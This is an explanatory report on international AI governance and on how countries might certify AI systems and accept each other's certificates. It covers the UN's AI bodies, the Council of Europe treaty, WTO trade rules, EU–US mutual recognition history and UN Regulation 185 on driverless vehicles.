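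Japan sees the framework as a way to connect different national approaches. Iida said Japanese officials had been working with colleagues from Southeast Asia, particularly Singapore, to compare the Hiroshima framework with the region's own framework for advanced models. They found many more similarities than gaps, and he attributed many of the gaps to social or cultural differences. This is encouraging, but both frameworks are voluntary, and governments can more easily overlook a difference in wording when no company will lose access to a market because of it.

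### UNESCO's recommendation and the General Assembly

In the 2021 *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, the members of UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, agreed that governments should introduce impact assessments for AI, covering human rights among other things. They also agreed that it should be possible to audit AI systems and trace their decisions. The text encourages governments to consider certifying AI systems and recognising each other's certificates, with closer scrutiny for more sensitive uses and without putting small firms at a disadvantage.

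Five years ago, almost every country in the world endorsed a recommendation that included mutually recognised AI certificates as an idea to consider. The recommendation classes certification as "soft governance" and provides no criteria for a certificate, no means of approving certifiers and no procedure for one country to recognise another's results.

UNESCO's constitution does impose two small binding duties. Members must submit each recommendation to their competent national authorities within a year and report on what they have done about it. A government can meet both duties by considering AI certification, rejecting it and reporting the rejection, but it breaches the constitution if it never reports.

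UNESCO has also produced a questionnaire for assessing the ethical impact of a particular system. A city government that wanted to buy the hiring tool could use the questionnaire to ask the tool's maker about training data, complaints and effects on disadvantaged applicants. The city would have to judge the answers itself, and another city could reach a different conclusion from the same answers.

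In March 2024 the UN General Assembly, in which every member country has one vote, adopted resolution 78/265. The resolution, proposed by the United States, encourages countries to manage the risks of civilian AI, assess its impacts and develop internationally compatible technical tools and standards. In July the Assembly adopted resolution 78/311, a Chinese proposal on helping developing countries build and use AI. In September world leaders agreed on the Global Digital Compact, a broader text on digital cooperation that calls on standards organisations to work together on AI standards that uphold safety, reliability, sustainability and human rights.

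All three are recommendations. Under the UN Charter, the General Assembly can bind members on the UN's internal affairs, such as its budget, but not on how they regulate products. It can therefore create a UN body by resolution, as it has for AI, but it cannot order members to accept a certificate.

### A scientific panel that does not recommend policy

On 26 August 2025 the Assembly adopted resolution 79/325 by consensus. It set the terms for two bodies that the Compact had promised, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Chatham House's *Can the UN’s new AI governance efforts weather the AI race?* (2025) points out that neither body's remit covers military uses, and that this raises questions about technology with both civilian and military uses. The exclusion matters little for product certification, because the EU AI Act also exempts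 military systems.

The Panel has 40 experts and two co-chairs, one from a developed country and one from a developing country. Its job is to review existing research on the opportunities, risks and effects of AI and report every year. The resolution calls for reports that are relevant to policy but do not prescribe it, much like those of the UN's climate panel. The experts can therefore tell governments how reliable a testing method is, but they do not advise them to make the test compulsory.

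This restraint makes sense because governments that disagree about regulation may still accept the same findings, and they would have less reason to fight over the Panel's membership if its reports carried no instructions. But certification requires choices that evidence alone cannot settle. For example, if the Panel reported that two tests for bias gave conflicting results for the same hiring tool, someone else would still have to choose between the tests and decide how much bias is too much.

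The Panel's experts completed a preliminary first report in three months, according to Xinhua's *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system* (2026). Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) says the report identified problems including a lack of robust ways to evaluate autonomous AI agents and reduce bias. Any body trying to certify such systems internationally would face that problem first.

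### The Global Dialogue of July 2026

The Dialogue is a yearly meeting of governments, companies, researchers and campaigners, and it cannot adopt binding decisions. Its mandate includes making countries' approaches to AI more compatible, which Tech Policy Press' *UN Reaches Consensus on AI* lists among the resolution's three priorities. Its co-chairs write a summary, but governments do not negotiate the text, which reduces its political weight, according to Global Partners Digital's *UN AI Governance*.

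The first Dialogue took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. More than 3,000 people attended, including over 60 ministers and delegations from 163 countries, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. The co-chairs, the UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, released their 18-page summary on 8 September.

The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists four areas of "emerging convergence" that the co-chairs observed: the promise of AI for development; the gaps between countries in computing power, data and skills; the protection of human rights, especially children's; and the need for international cooperation. Cooperation includes interoperability, meaning rules and systems that work together without being identical. The co-chairs wrote that countries needed to work together to "advance inclusive and interoperable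 approaches", find possible areas of agreement and make existing initiatives more coherent. They described the UN's role as a "convening platform".

That is far from an agreement on common tests, let alone certificates. The co-chairs also acknowledged continuing differences over the "scope, priorities and institutional forms of AI governance" (quoted in Center on International Cooperation, *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI*, 2026). Governments did not have to approve the summary, so a government that dislikes a point of convergence can say that it never agreed.

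At the session on safe and trustworthy AI, a facilitator from the World Intellectual Property Organization called full harmonisation of AI rules unrealistic and compared the rules to electrical plugs, which differ between countries but work anywhere with an adapter. Paula Bogantes Zamora of Costa Rica, a co-chair of the session, argued that the world had enough AI principles and now needed "a common way to prove they're being implemented".

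Costa Rica proposed starting with "minimal viable interoperability". Before the 2027 meeting, countries would work on shared terms, comparable risk categories, consistent documentation, compatible incident reports and methods for evaluating AI in many languages, while preparing for mutual recognition of testing, auditing and certification. This order is sensible because if Costa Rica and Japan described a product's risks in the same terms and required the same documents, the hiring firm could reuse most of its paperwork even if neither country ever accepted the other's certificate.

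Her other argument was about who would write the tests. She said that institutions in the United States and China had produced 94 notable AI models in 2025, compared with 13 in the rest of the world, and that the countries with the most computing power have more say over which risks and languages get tested. A hiring tool might pass a test in English but misread applications in a Spanish variant or a Creole language that no test covered. If Costa Rica accepted the foreign certificate, the omission would harm its applicants.

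Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for digital technologies, suggested linking regulatory sandboxes, in which companies test products under a regulator's supervision before wide release. Regulators in several countries could then run joint trials and share the evidence. Rebecca Finlay of the Partnership on AI, a non-profit, called for an international system of standards, outside evaluation and verification to make sense of what companies disclose. In its written submission, the OECD (2026) offered to help make governance approaches more compatible. These were contributions to a discussion, and the meeting had no power to adopt them.

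### The split over human rights

*Dialogue as Governance* (Ayalew, Bello y Villarino and Johns, 2026) compares national statements at the Dialogue and concludes that governments are divided over the need for a global approach to AI based on human rights. The EU, Australia and Uruguay called for AI grounded in international human rights law. The joint statement of the Group of 77 and China, a large bloc of developing countries, did not mention human rights, and neither did the statements of Japan, Türkiye and a group of countries that promotes cooperation on AI skills and capacity.

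Ayalew and colleagues may be reading too much into the omission of human rights from some statements. Japan didn't mention human rights in its statement, but it signed the Council of Europe's treaty on AI and human rights in February 2025. Uruguay stressed human rights in its national statement, but as a member of the Group of 77 it also joined a group statement that left them out. Speakers had little time, and a bloc's statement tends to contain only what all its members want to emphasise. The evidence supports the more modest conclusion that many governments gave access to AI a higher priority than human rights. Ayalew and colleagues themselves consider universal access the theme most likely to lead to commitments.

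Even a difference in priorities would affect certification, more for some products than for others. Governments can agree on how often software should detect a tumour without discussing human rights. But a certificate for a hiring tool has to include a judgement about discrimination, and a government that regards discrimination as a matter for its own courts has little reason to accept that judgement from abroad.

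The next Dialogue is due in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, co-chaired by the UN ambassadors of Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea. According to the Center on International Cooperation, a research centre at New York University, the co-chairs must hold consultations in which governments agree on "common understandings" about priorities for international AI governance, as a contribution to the September 2027 review of the Global Digital Compact. This is harder than their predecessors' task because governments would have to accept the text, which they did not have to do with the 2026 summary, although it would still not bind them. The Center's earlier article, *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026), warned that the universal membership that gives the UN its legitimacy also makes it hard to agree on more than the lowest common denominator.

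### The Council of Europe's treaty

The Council of Europe opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence for signature in September 2024. Countries outside Europe can join, and Canada, Israel and Japan have signed. The convention covers AI used by public authorities and by companies acting on their behalf. For the rest of the private sector, each country can either apply the treaty's obligations or address the risks through other suitable measures. A city council using the hiring tool would be fully covered, while the effect on a supermarket using it would depend on the country's choice.

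Article 16 requires each party to have measures to identify, assess, prevent and mitigate the risks that AI systems pose to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The measures must take account of how severe and how likely the harm is, and must include monitoring and documentation. Where appropriate, they must also require testing before a system's first use and again after significant changes.

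The treaty does not require certification. Article 16 does not specify who should do the testing, so a country could comply through notified bodies, self-assessment or inspections by a regulator. The treaty also does not oblige one party to accept another's test results. The Council of Europe has published a method for assessing risks and impacts, HUDERIA, but countries can use a different one.

Enforcement is also fairly light. Each party must report to a conference of all the parties within two years of joining and regularly after that. Each must also have an independent domestic body to oversee compliance. The parties must settle disputes by negotiation or other peaceful means. The treaty binds governments, so companies have to obey only the national laws that put it into effect.

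A country that signs the convention must also ratify it to become a party. The convention needs five ratifications to enter into force, at least three of them by members of the Council of Europe (Wahl, *Anniversary of CoE's AI Convention*). The Council of Europe (2026) counted 21 signatories when Albania signed on 15 June 2026. The EU had ratified on 15 May, but the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* gave no date for entry into force.

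The EU's ratification counts towards the five that the treaty needs, but not towards the three that must come from members of the Council of Europe, because the EU is not itself a member. EU countries have left the treaty to the EU, so those three will probably have to come from the other 19 members, such as Britain, Switzerland and Ukraine. Three months must pass after the last necessary ratification, and the treaty then takes effect on the first day of the following month. If that ratification came on 10 January 2027, for example, the treaty would take effect on 1 May.

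### Why an assessor cannot certify against a principle

The OECD's transparency principle would need much more detail before anyone could certify an AI system against it. Under the principle, those responsible for a system should provide "meaningful information, appropriate to the context". This includes telling people when they are dealing with AI, explaining in plain language what led to a result where this is "feasible and useful", and giving people harmed by a result enough information to challenge it.

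An assessor could check the first of these in a few minutes by looking for a notice on the job application page. The explanation is harder to check. Suppose the hiring tool rejects 100 applicants and sends each a message that their work history lowered their score. Three assessors examine it.

- The first checks whether every applicant received an explanation in plain language. All 100 did, and the tool passes.
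- The second asks the applicants to say in their own words why they were rejected and how they could object. Only 62 can. The principle contains no pass mark, so the assessor has to make one up.
- The third changes the work history in each application, leaves everything else alone and runs the tool again. The scores hardly move, so the explanation was false, and the tool fails.

All three have applied the principle faithfully. The maker could also argue that a true explanation was not feasible because the tool relies on a neural network, and the principle includes no test for whether that excuse is good enough.

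Companies already meet this problem when they try to follow several sets of rules at once. Syed Ahmed of the Indian technology company Infosys told the Geneva meeting that his firm had tried to build an AI model that would match the requirements of different laws and standards, but it worked only for the headings, not the details. He said that transparency in the ISO standard means that a model can be explained, while in the EU AI Act it means providing evidence such as system logs. His summary of the Act is a little loose, because the Act treats logs mainly under record-keeping and requires transparency chiefly through information for users. But this supports his point, because it shows that even an expert can confuse which duties fall under which term.

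A legislator or standards committee would have to set a requirement, a method and a threshold to make the OECD's transparency principle testable. For a hiring tool, a rule might require the firm to tell each rejected applicant which three factors lowered their score most. The assessor would then alter those factors in 500 sample applications, and the tool would pass if the score changed as the explanation implied in at least 95% of cases. Another country could apply the same principle but require only one factor, a test of whether applicants understand the explanation, or a conversation with a human recruiter. The tool's maker could therefore face five different transparency tests in five countries that all endorse the OECD's principles.

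## How do governments come to accept each other's certificates?

Governments usually accept each other's certificates through mutual recognition agreements. These treaties cover named product sectors and work only once regulators trust the other side's assessors. *The contribution of mutual recognition to international regulatory co-operation* (Correia de Brito, Kauffmann and Pelkmans, 2016) counted more than 130 of them, most often for telecoms equipment, medicines and electronic goods. No such agreement appears to cover assessments under the EU AI Act. World trade law encourages governments to negotiate these agreements but does not oblige them to sign one.

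### Six degrees of acceptance

Suppose a firm in Country A makes software that looks for tumours in X-rays and wants to sell it in Country B, which requires an outside assessment. Country B can make this easier in six ways, and each requires it to give up more than the last.

1. Exchanging information. The two regulators tell each other about their rules, rejected products and accidents. Country B gives up staff time and some confidentiality. The firm still goes through Country B's whole procedure.
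2. Using the same standards. Both countries measure missed tumours in the same way. Country B gives up the freedom to design its own test, and has to persuade a committee when it wants to change the shared one. The firm can prepare for one test but still takes it twice.
3. Accepting foreign test data. Country B's assessor reads a laboratory report from Country A instead of repeating the test, as OECD countries already do for chemicals. Country B gives up control over how the evidence is produced, but it still reviews the evidence and makes the decision.
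4. Accepting foreign assessment bodies. An assessor in Country A checks the software against Country B's rules and issues a certificate that is valid in Country B. Country B gives up the choice of assessor and the check on each product before sale, but keeps its rules.
5. Treating foreign rules as equivalent. Country B decides that Country A's rules protect patients as well as its own do, and admits software that meets only Country A's rules. It gives up its own technical requirements for those imports.
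6. Accepting one approval everywhere. A group of countries shares one set of rules, and an approval from any of them counts in all, as with many vehicle parts under a UN agreement. Country B gives up its own decision, except for an emergency power to stop a dangerous product.

Under a mutual recognition agreement, countries normally accept each other's assessment bodies but not each other's rules. A certificate that software meets Country A's law would therefore not be accepted in Country B. Correia de Brito and colleagues found only two arrangements under which countries accept each other's rules for goods in general, the EU's internal market and the one between Australia and New Zealand. Both depend on unusually close political and economic ties.

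The savings from accepting foreign assessors are also limited. Most of the cost of technical trade barriers comes from differences between the rules, which an ordinary agreement does not change. If the five countries in the first section accepted each other's assessors but kept five sets of requirements, the maker of the hiring tool could hire a single local assessor, but it would still have to meet all five sets and pay the assessor to check each one.

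### What world trade law requires

The Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade (TBT Agreement) binds every member of the World Trade Organization (WTO). According to the WTO's *Technical barriers to trade*, it aims to keep product rules and conformity assessment from discriminating or unnecessarily obstructing trade, while leaving governments free to protect health, safety and the environment.

Article 2 covers the rules themselves. Governments must treat foreign products no worse than similar domestic ones, and must not restrict trade more than a legitimate objective requires. They must base their rules on relevant international standards unless these would be ineffective or inappropriate. They must also give favourable consideration to accepting another member's different rules as equivalent.

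Article 5 applies similar principles to conformity assessment. A procedure may be no stricter than necessary to give the importing country adequate confidence that products comply, given the harm non-compliance could cause. An on-site audit would be easier to justify for tumour-detection software than for a spell-checker. Authorities must also work quickly, ask only for information they need, protect trade secrets, charge foreign firms fair fees and have a procedure for complaints.

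Under Article 6, members must accept the results of each other's assessments "whenever possible", even if the procedures differ. But the importing country must first be satisfied that the foreign procedure gives as much assurance as its own. It can ask for consultations on whether the foreign assessors are competent, and must take accreditation into account as evidence that they are. The article encourages, but does not require, members to negotiate mutual recognition agreements when others ask.

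Under Article 9, governments that require proof of conformity must, wherever practicable, create international systems of conformity assessment and take part in them. An international AI certification system could therefore have some support in existing treaty law, but a reluctant government could easily cite the words "wherever practicable" to justify staying out.

The exceptions are broad. A government can depart from international guidance on assessment for reasons that include national security, preventing deceptive practices, health, safety and technological problems. In an emergency, it can adopt a rule first and notify the WTO afterwards. The agreement also does not cover the specifications that public bodies write for their own purchases, so a city buying the hiring tool could set its own. Article 2 does not name preventing discrimination at work as a legitimate objective, but its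 list is open-ended, and the EU would have a good case for adding it.

It is less clear whether the agreement covers AI at all. It applies to products, while services fall under a separate WTO agreement. An X-ray machine with built-in AI is clearly a product, but a hiring tool that employers rent through a web browser looks more like a service. Ko (2026), a South Korean trade official, examines the legal problems that the AI Act raises for the TBT Agreement in *EU AI Act가 WTO TBT 협정의 이행에 제기하는 법적 도전과 과제*. Ko points out that AI has features of both products and services, and adds that the agreement's drafters had unchanging physical goods in mind. Sekine (2024), in *EU’s AI Regulation and International Economic Law*, likewise considers WTO rules ill-suited to governing AI. The EU seems to accept that the agreement is relevant, because the AI Act's preamble cites it.

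WTO members can question each other's rules in the TBT Committee without starting a formal dispute, and they have discussed AI there. eTrade for all's *Members discuss cybersecurity, intangible digital products, raise over 60 trade concerns* describes a 2023 session on the difficulty of regulating evolving digital products, including AI. WTO's *New Specific Trade Concerns* (2023) records that China raised a concern about the EU's proposed cybersecurity rules for products with digital elements, which cover much of the same software as AI rules. Azevedo (2025) uses WTO notification data to study how the organization has dealt with AI regulation, including the EU's. These sources do not establish that a member has lodged a formal concern about the AI Act itself.

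### Foreign assessors under the EU AI Act

*Article 39* of the AI Act (European Commission) allows foreign bodies to do the work of notified bodies on two conditions. The EU must have an agreement with the body's home country, and the body must meet the Act's requirements for notified bodies or "ensure an equivalent level of compliance". Even then, the EU side "may" authorise the body but does not have to. A Canadian assessor authorised in this way would check a facial-recognition system against EU law, so the EU would accept the assessor without treating Canadian rules as equivalent to its own.

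Recital 127, in the preamble to the EU AI Act, says that the Commission should "actively explore" international instruments for recognizing certificates across borders, and in particular pursue mutual recognition agreements. Recitals guide interpretation but impose no duty. Sekine observed in 2024 that the EU was not promoting AI governance in its free trade or digital economy agreements.

Such an agreement would matter for biometrics and for AI in regulated products. It would not help the hiring tool, because its maker can do the self-assessment as easily from São Paulo as from Paris.

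No agreement under Article 39 appears to exist or to be under negotiation. Existing agreements do not automatically extend to the AI Act, because they cover only the sectors and laws they list. Switzerland is the most obvious candidate for a new one. Its current agreement with the EU covers 20 product sectors, according to the Swiss Federal Council's *Mutual Recognition Agreement (MRA)* (2026), but Mondaq's *Artificial Intelligence: An Update*, a legal commentary, notes that it does not cover the AI Act's high-risk requirements. A Swiss maker of X-ray software would have to meet those requirements separately, even if a recognised Swiss body had already assessed the product.

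The EU and Switzerland signed an updated agreement in March 2026. It still needs ratification, and MedTech Europe expects a public vote in Switzerland (*EU–Switzerland relations*, 2026). An arrangement for AI Act assessments is so far only an option. The law firm CMS lists it among the further measures Switzerland could take (*Switzerland to ratify Europe's landmark AI Framework Convention*). Machinery might be easier than medical software, because the EU will put its AI requirements for machines into its machinery law, and the Swiss agreement already covers machinery.

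Recognition can also lapse when rules change. When new EU rules on medical devices took effect in May 2021, the EU and Switzerland had not updated the corresponding chapter of their mutual recognition agreement. Swiss manufacturers then had to meet the same obligations as those from any other non-EU country, according to Chambers' *Mutual recognition of medical devices between the EU and Switzerland* (2026). An AI agreement would face this risk often, since the EU amended the AI Act before most of its high-risk rules had begun to apply.

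In August 2025 the EU and the United States committed to negotiating a mutual recognition agreement on cybersecurity, the closest topic to AI on the transatlantic agenda. *A practical path to EU-US cybersecurity mutual recognition* (2026), a paper from the technology industry association DIGITALEUROPE, proposes starting with assessment bodies and agreed test results. That could give regulators practice in relying on each other's software testers, but a hiring tool can pass security tests and still be biased.

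### What happened to the EU–US agreement of 1998

The EU and the United States have tried mutual recognition on a large scale before. The *Agreement on Mutual Recognition* (1998) between the European Community and the United States has a general framework and six sector-specific annexes. Business leaders had campaigned for "one standard, one test, accepted everywhere", and some estimates put the savings above $1.5 billion, but the results fell well short of that.

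| Sector | Did recognition work? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Telecoms equipment | Yes, from December 2000 | Growing use of international standards |
| Electromagnetic compatibility (interference between devices) | Yes, from December 2000 | Simple annex, many qualified assessors |
| Recreational boats | From June 2000 until 2006 | The EU added noise and emissions rules that the annex did not cover |
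| Electrical safety | No | The US regulator rejected European assessors |
| Medical devices | No; defunct in 2003 | The US regulator would not give up its own control |
| Medicines (factory inspections) | Not until November 2017 | The US regulator had to evaluate each EU country |

Even the parts of the agreement that worked mattered less than planned. The EU began to let manufacturers declare their own compliance, first for telecoms equipment and later for electromagnetic compatibility, so American exporters no longer needed a certificate that the agreement could help them get. American boat builders mostly kept using the European certifiers they already knew. Correia de Brito and colleagues conclude that mutual recognition is easiest in lightly regulated markets, where firms need it least. They estimate that the parts that worked covered only about a fifth of the trade in the main sectors.

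In electrical safety, the dispute was over who could vouch for an assessor. Under the annex, the US workplace safety agency, OSHA, was to rely on European authorities to inspect European laboratories. OSHA received applications from 15 countries, largely in languages other than English and without much sign that those authorities had reviewed them. It insisted on its own visits, charged for them and turned down several applicants. The Europeans considered this a breach of the agreement, but OSHA did not trust the paperwork it had received. Both complaints seem fair, and a committee that wanted the annex to work could probably have resolved them.

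The medical devices annex is the closest precedent for AI, and the least encouraging. It excluded high-risk devices from the start. For the rest, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had three years, later extended by two, to build confidence in European assessors, but the two sides never finished the work. TACD, an alliance of American and European consumer organisations, objected in its *Briefing Paper on Mutual Recognition Agreements* (2001) that the annex handed a regulator's duties to private bodies in another country. The framework preserved each side's regulatory authority and allowed it to suspend foreign assessors, but a patient harmed by a badly assessed device would still have struggled to hold a private company on another continent to account.

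A 2017 amendment eventually revived the medicines annex, and the EU and the FDA now rely on each other's inspections of drug factories. This took considerable work. According to the European Medicines Agency's *Questions & Answers on the impact of Mutual Recognition Agreement* (2026), the FDA confirmed the competence of inspectors from the 27 current EU countries in 11 batches between November 2017 and July 2019. The confirmations for veterinary medicines took from May 2023 to May 2026. Both sides can still inspect factories in the other's territory in exceptional cases.

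This success involves public regulators trusting each other rather than private certifiers. It covers how factories work but not whether a medicine should be on sale. The nearest equivalent for AI would be for each country to accept foreign audits of a developer's quality-management system but still make its own decision about the product. That would save work for a firm with many products.

In 2004, after these and similar disappointments with Canada and Japan, the Commission concluded that new traditional agreements, made without first aligning rules, were not worth pursuing. It also noted that a political agreement cannot guarantee results when an independent agency has to carry it out. Under Recital 127, the Commission should now pursue mutual recognition for AI, where rules differ even more than they did for electrical goods. A country whose AI law resembles the EU's, such as Vietnam,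 may therefore be an easier partner than the United States, even though the EU trades much more with the United States.

Aligned rules clearly helped with marine equipment. Both sides already followed rules from the International Maritime Organization, a UN agency, and in 2004 they agreed fairly easily to accept each other's approvals for 49 types of equipment.

### Why bilateral agreements scale badly

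Ten countries that want to recognise each other's certificates through bilateral agreements need 45 agreements, one for each pair of countries. Twenty countries need 190. An eleventh country joining the first ten would have to negotiate ten more agreements.

Evaluating assessors takes even more work, because both countries in each agreement must evaluate the other's assessors. Ten countries with 45 agreements between them need 90 evaluations, or 540 if every agreement covers six sectors, as the EU–US one did.

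Governments still need separate treaties even when their laws are similar. Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein apply the same product rules as the EU, but the United States signed a separate agreement with them in 2005. It mirrors parts of the US–EU agreement, according to NIST, the US government's measurement and standards agency. When Britain left the EU, the Swiss–EU agreement stopped covering its trade with Switzerland. Britain and Switzerland have been rebuilding recognition sector by sector, and added three more sectors in December 2025, according to the Swiss Federal Council's *Agreement with the United Kingdom on mutual recognition of conformity assessments extended* (2025).

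A single treaty among the ten countries would replace 45 negotiations with one, though a harder one. To reduce the other work too, the treaty would have to set common requirements, at least for the products it covered, as well as commit the countries to accept each other's certificates. If their requirements differed, an assessor in any of the ten would have to master ten sets of rules.

A recognition agreement among ten countries would need a joint team to evaluate each country's assessors on behalf of all the others. This would take ten evaluations, compared with 90 if each country evaluated every other country's assessors itself. Accreditation networks already do something similar for laboratories and certifiers. Each country would have to accept certificates from assessors its own officials had never visited. Because a firm could choose the most lenient assessor, members would need a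 quick way to suspend careless ones and to warn each other about dangerous products.

Finally, the treaty would need a way to change its rules. Certificates for boats lost recognition because one side added requirements that the annex did not cover. With ten members, any of them could cause the same problem. If every change needed unanimous consent, any member could also keep an outdated test in force.

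The IECEE-CB scheme, a private system for electrical products, shows that the multilateral approach can work. Certifiers in 57 countries accept a safety report from any one of them. But the scheme depends on shared international standards and does not bind governments.

### The proposal for the G7

In *G7 France: The Évian Summit*, a collection of essays for the summit, Chan, Alden and Bjola (2026) urge the G7 countries to accept each other's pre-deployment assessments of high-risk AI agents (systems that plan and carry out tasks in several steps with little supervision). They present mutual acceptance as a first step while full harmonisation is out of reach, and warn that common rules will meet more resistance once countries depend on incompatible products. They also propose a shared system for reporting incidents.

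G7 governments have little to accept from each other so far, although Chan and colleagues make a reasonable case for speed. The EU's high-risk assessments are not yet compulsory, American testing of frontier models is voluntary, and Japan's AI law requires no assessment. Faveri and colleagues report that Canada's AI bill died when parliament was prorogued. Chan and colleagues also note that no agreed international standards exist for judging whether an agent is safe before deployment. The G7 would be trying to accept foreign assessments before agreeing on what they should measure, and the 1998 agreement failed in its more heavily regulated sectors even though established tests already existed.

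The essay's leading examples, autonomous cyber defence and military decision support, are probably the worst place to start. A defence ministry will not readily show an ally how its system fails, so the ally would have to take the assessment on trust. The AI Act also excludes military systems, so Article 39 would not apply to them. For civilian products, France, Germany and Italy could not sign a recognition agreement on their own, because the EU negotiates trade agreements for them.

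Chan and colleagues also propose a remedy that does not match the danger they describe. They compare AI agents to thousands of self-driving vehicles on roads without shared traffic rules, where the main risk comes from how the vehicles interact rather than from a fault in any one of them. Assessing a single agent before release could easily miss that risk. For example, two trading agents might each pass every test and still drive a price down by reacting to each other's sales.

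Incident reports would be more likely to reveal such a problem, and sharing them requires much less of governments. The G7 could start with civilian AI agents in hospitals or power grids, agree on what counts as an incident, and then exchange test results for the systems involved. Each regulator would still make its own decisions, and would learn whether other countries' tests had detected the faults that later caused harm.

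## How does the UN's certification of driverless cars work?

National authorities, not the UN, will certify driverless cars under UN Regulation No. 185, and every country that applies the regulation must accept the others' approvals. Governments voted for it on 24 June 2026, and it will take effect on 30 January 2027 unless more than a fifth of the members of the treaty behind it object before then. The United States and China belong only to a second treaty, under which governments agreed on the same technical rules but do not have to accept each other's approvals.

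### One forum, two treaties

The World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, usually called WP.29, has existed since 1952, according to The Star's *UN* (2024). It is part of the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), a regional body with 56 member states. Countries outside UNECE can also join its treaties, as Japan and Australia have. At WP.29, government vehicle specialists meet with carmakers and technology companies.

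The older treaty, the 1958 Agreement, relies on type approval, which means that a government authority must certify that a product's design meets the regulations before the manufacturer can sell it. Under the current text, published by the United Nations (2016), a country that applies a UN regulation must accept other countries' approvals "without requiring any further testing, documentation, certification or marking". This is the fullest of the six degrees of acceptance in the previous section. A country may also keep its own law if it accepts a UN approval as an alternative. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), for instance, sets out the EU's own approval procedure for fully automated vehicles.

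A new regulation needs four-fifths of the votes cast, and at least half of the parties must vote. The UN then notifies every party, and the regulation fails if more than a fifth of them, or at least 13 of 62, object within six months. A party can also let a regulation pass without applying it, start applying it later with 60 days' notice, or stop applying it with a year's notice. Uzbekistan joined in October 2025 and excluded 11 regulations from the start, according to Verdragenbank, the Dutch government's treaty database.

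The EU casts the votes of its member states together. GlobalAutoRegs' *World Forum for the Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations* records that the EU could pass a regulation alone under an earlier two-thirds rule, and that Australia, Japan, Malaysia and Russia proposed the higher threshold that replaced it. The EU can still block a regulation with its 27 votes. Amendments need the same majority among the countries that apply the regulation, so no other single member can keep an outdated test in force, which was one of the dangers of a multilateral recognition treaty.

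The second treaty is the 1998 Agreement, which is unrelated to the EU–US agreement of the same year. Under UNECE's *Agreement On Global Technical Regulations For Wheeled Vehicles, Equipment And Parts* (1998), governments agree on technical rules, and each then decides whether to adopt them into its own law. This suits the United States, where manufacturers declare that their vehicles comply and no authority approves them before sale. Vehicle regulators call this self-certification, although it is a form of self-assessment.

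| | 1958 Agreement | 1998 Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Result | UN Regulations, with type approvals | Global Technical Regulations, without approvals |
| Majority | Four-fifths of votes cast | No party present and voting objects |
| After the vote | Fails if more than a fifth disagree within six months | Takes its place in a global registry at once |
| Main duty | Accept other countries' approvals under any regulation the country applies | Put the rule through the domestic process, if the country voted for it |
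| Way out | Decline to apply it, or stop at a year's notice | Decline to adopt it and give written reasons |
| Vote of 24 June 2026 | Unanimous; over half of 62 parties took part | 13 countries in favour |
| Membership | Includes the EU, Japan and Britain, but not the US, China or Canada | Includes all six |

A country that blocks a rule under the 1998 Agreement must explain its objection in writing within 60 days. If it doesn't, its vote counts as a yes.

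### The votes and the starting date

The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026) gives the results of the two votes. It reports that the 1958 parties agreed "to implement the new rules", which slightly overstates the commitment, because a country that voted yes can still decline to apply the regulation. It is therefore not yet known how many countries will accept a foreign approval of a driverless vehicle.

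A formal notice from the United Nations (2026) started the treaty's six-month objection period on 30 July, and the regulation will be adopted and take effect at the end of that period. UN News had expected it to enter into force much sooner, in roughly a month (*New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*). The notice gives the regulation's number, 185, in square brackets to mark it as a draft. GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a website that collects the forum's documents, lists amendments that put the same number into the final text.

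### Why the rules contain no pass mark

The regulation covers cars, buses, lorries and some light four-wheeled vehicles. It applies to systems that do all the driving while switched on, not those that assist a driver. Such a system must be free of unreasonable risk and drive at least as well as a "competent and careful human driver", according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* (2026). The law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) notes that the parallel text under the 1998 Agreement also relies on safety assurance rather than explicit performance metrics.

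A simple road test would be impractical because it would take too long, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose that careful human drivers injure someone once in every 2 million kilometres on certain city streets. A driverless minibus that was exactly as dangerous would have about a 5% chance of covering 6 million kilometres without injuring anyone. To show with 95% confidence that its minibus is no worse than a human driver, a manufacturer would therefore need about 6 million kilometres without an injury. Twenty minibuses that each drove 200 kilometres a day would take about four years to cover that distance, and a software update in the third year could make the earlier kilometres irrelevant.

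The drafters instead combined several weaker kinds of evidence. Japan's delegate, who co-chaired the drafting group, told WP.29 that the rules depend more on the manufacturer's safety management, a safety case and on-road monitoring than on strict pass/fail tests (GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) reproduces the session report). A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

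### One minibus, from application to sale abroad

Suppose a Japanese firm builds the minibus and wants to sell it in Norway, and both countries apply Regulation 185. The firm applies to Japan's approval authority, describing the vehicle and the conditions in which it is meant to drive itself, such as city streets at up to 30 km/h, by day or night, in rain but not in snow. The authority can delegate testing and inspection to a technical service (vehicle regulators' term for a conformity assessment body), but it remains responsible for the result.

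Auditors then examine the firm's safety management system, which must cover the driving system from design to retirement. According to draft guidance on GlobalAutoRegs, they check, for example, that the company's safety policy acknowledges the risks of its work, sets out who is responsible for safety and includes evidence of commitment. An auditor might ask who can stop a software release and look for an occasion when that person did so. Like the management-system certificates in the first section, this audit covers the firm rather than the minibus.

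The safety case covers the minibus itself and consists of claims, arguments and evidence. One claim might be that the minibus will stop for a pedestrian who steps out from behind a parked car. At 30 km/h, with half a second to react and firm braking, it needs about ten metres to stop. The argument would be that its sensors always recognise a pedestrian at more than ten metres, and the evidence would be a set of test results. An assessor can challenge any of these, for instance by asking whether the tests included a child in dark clothes at night.

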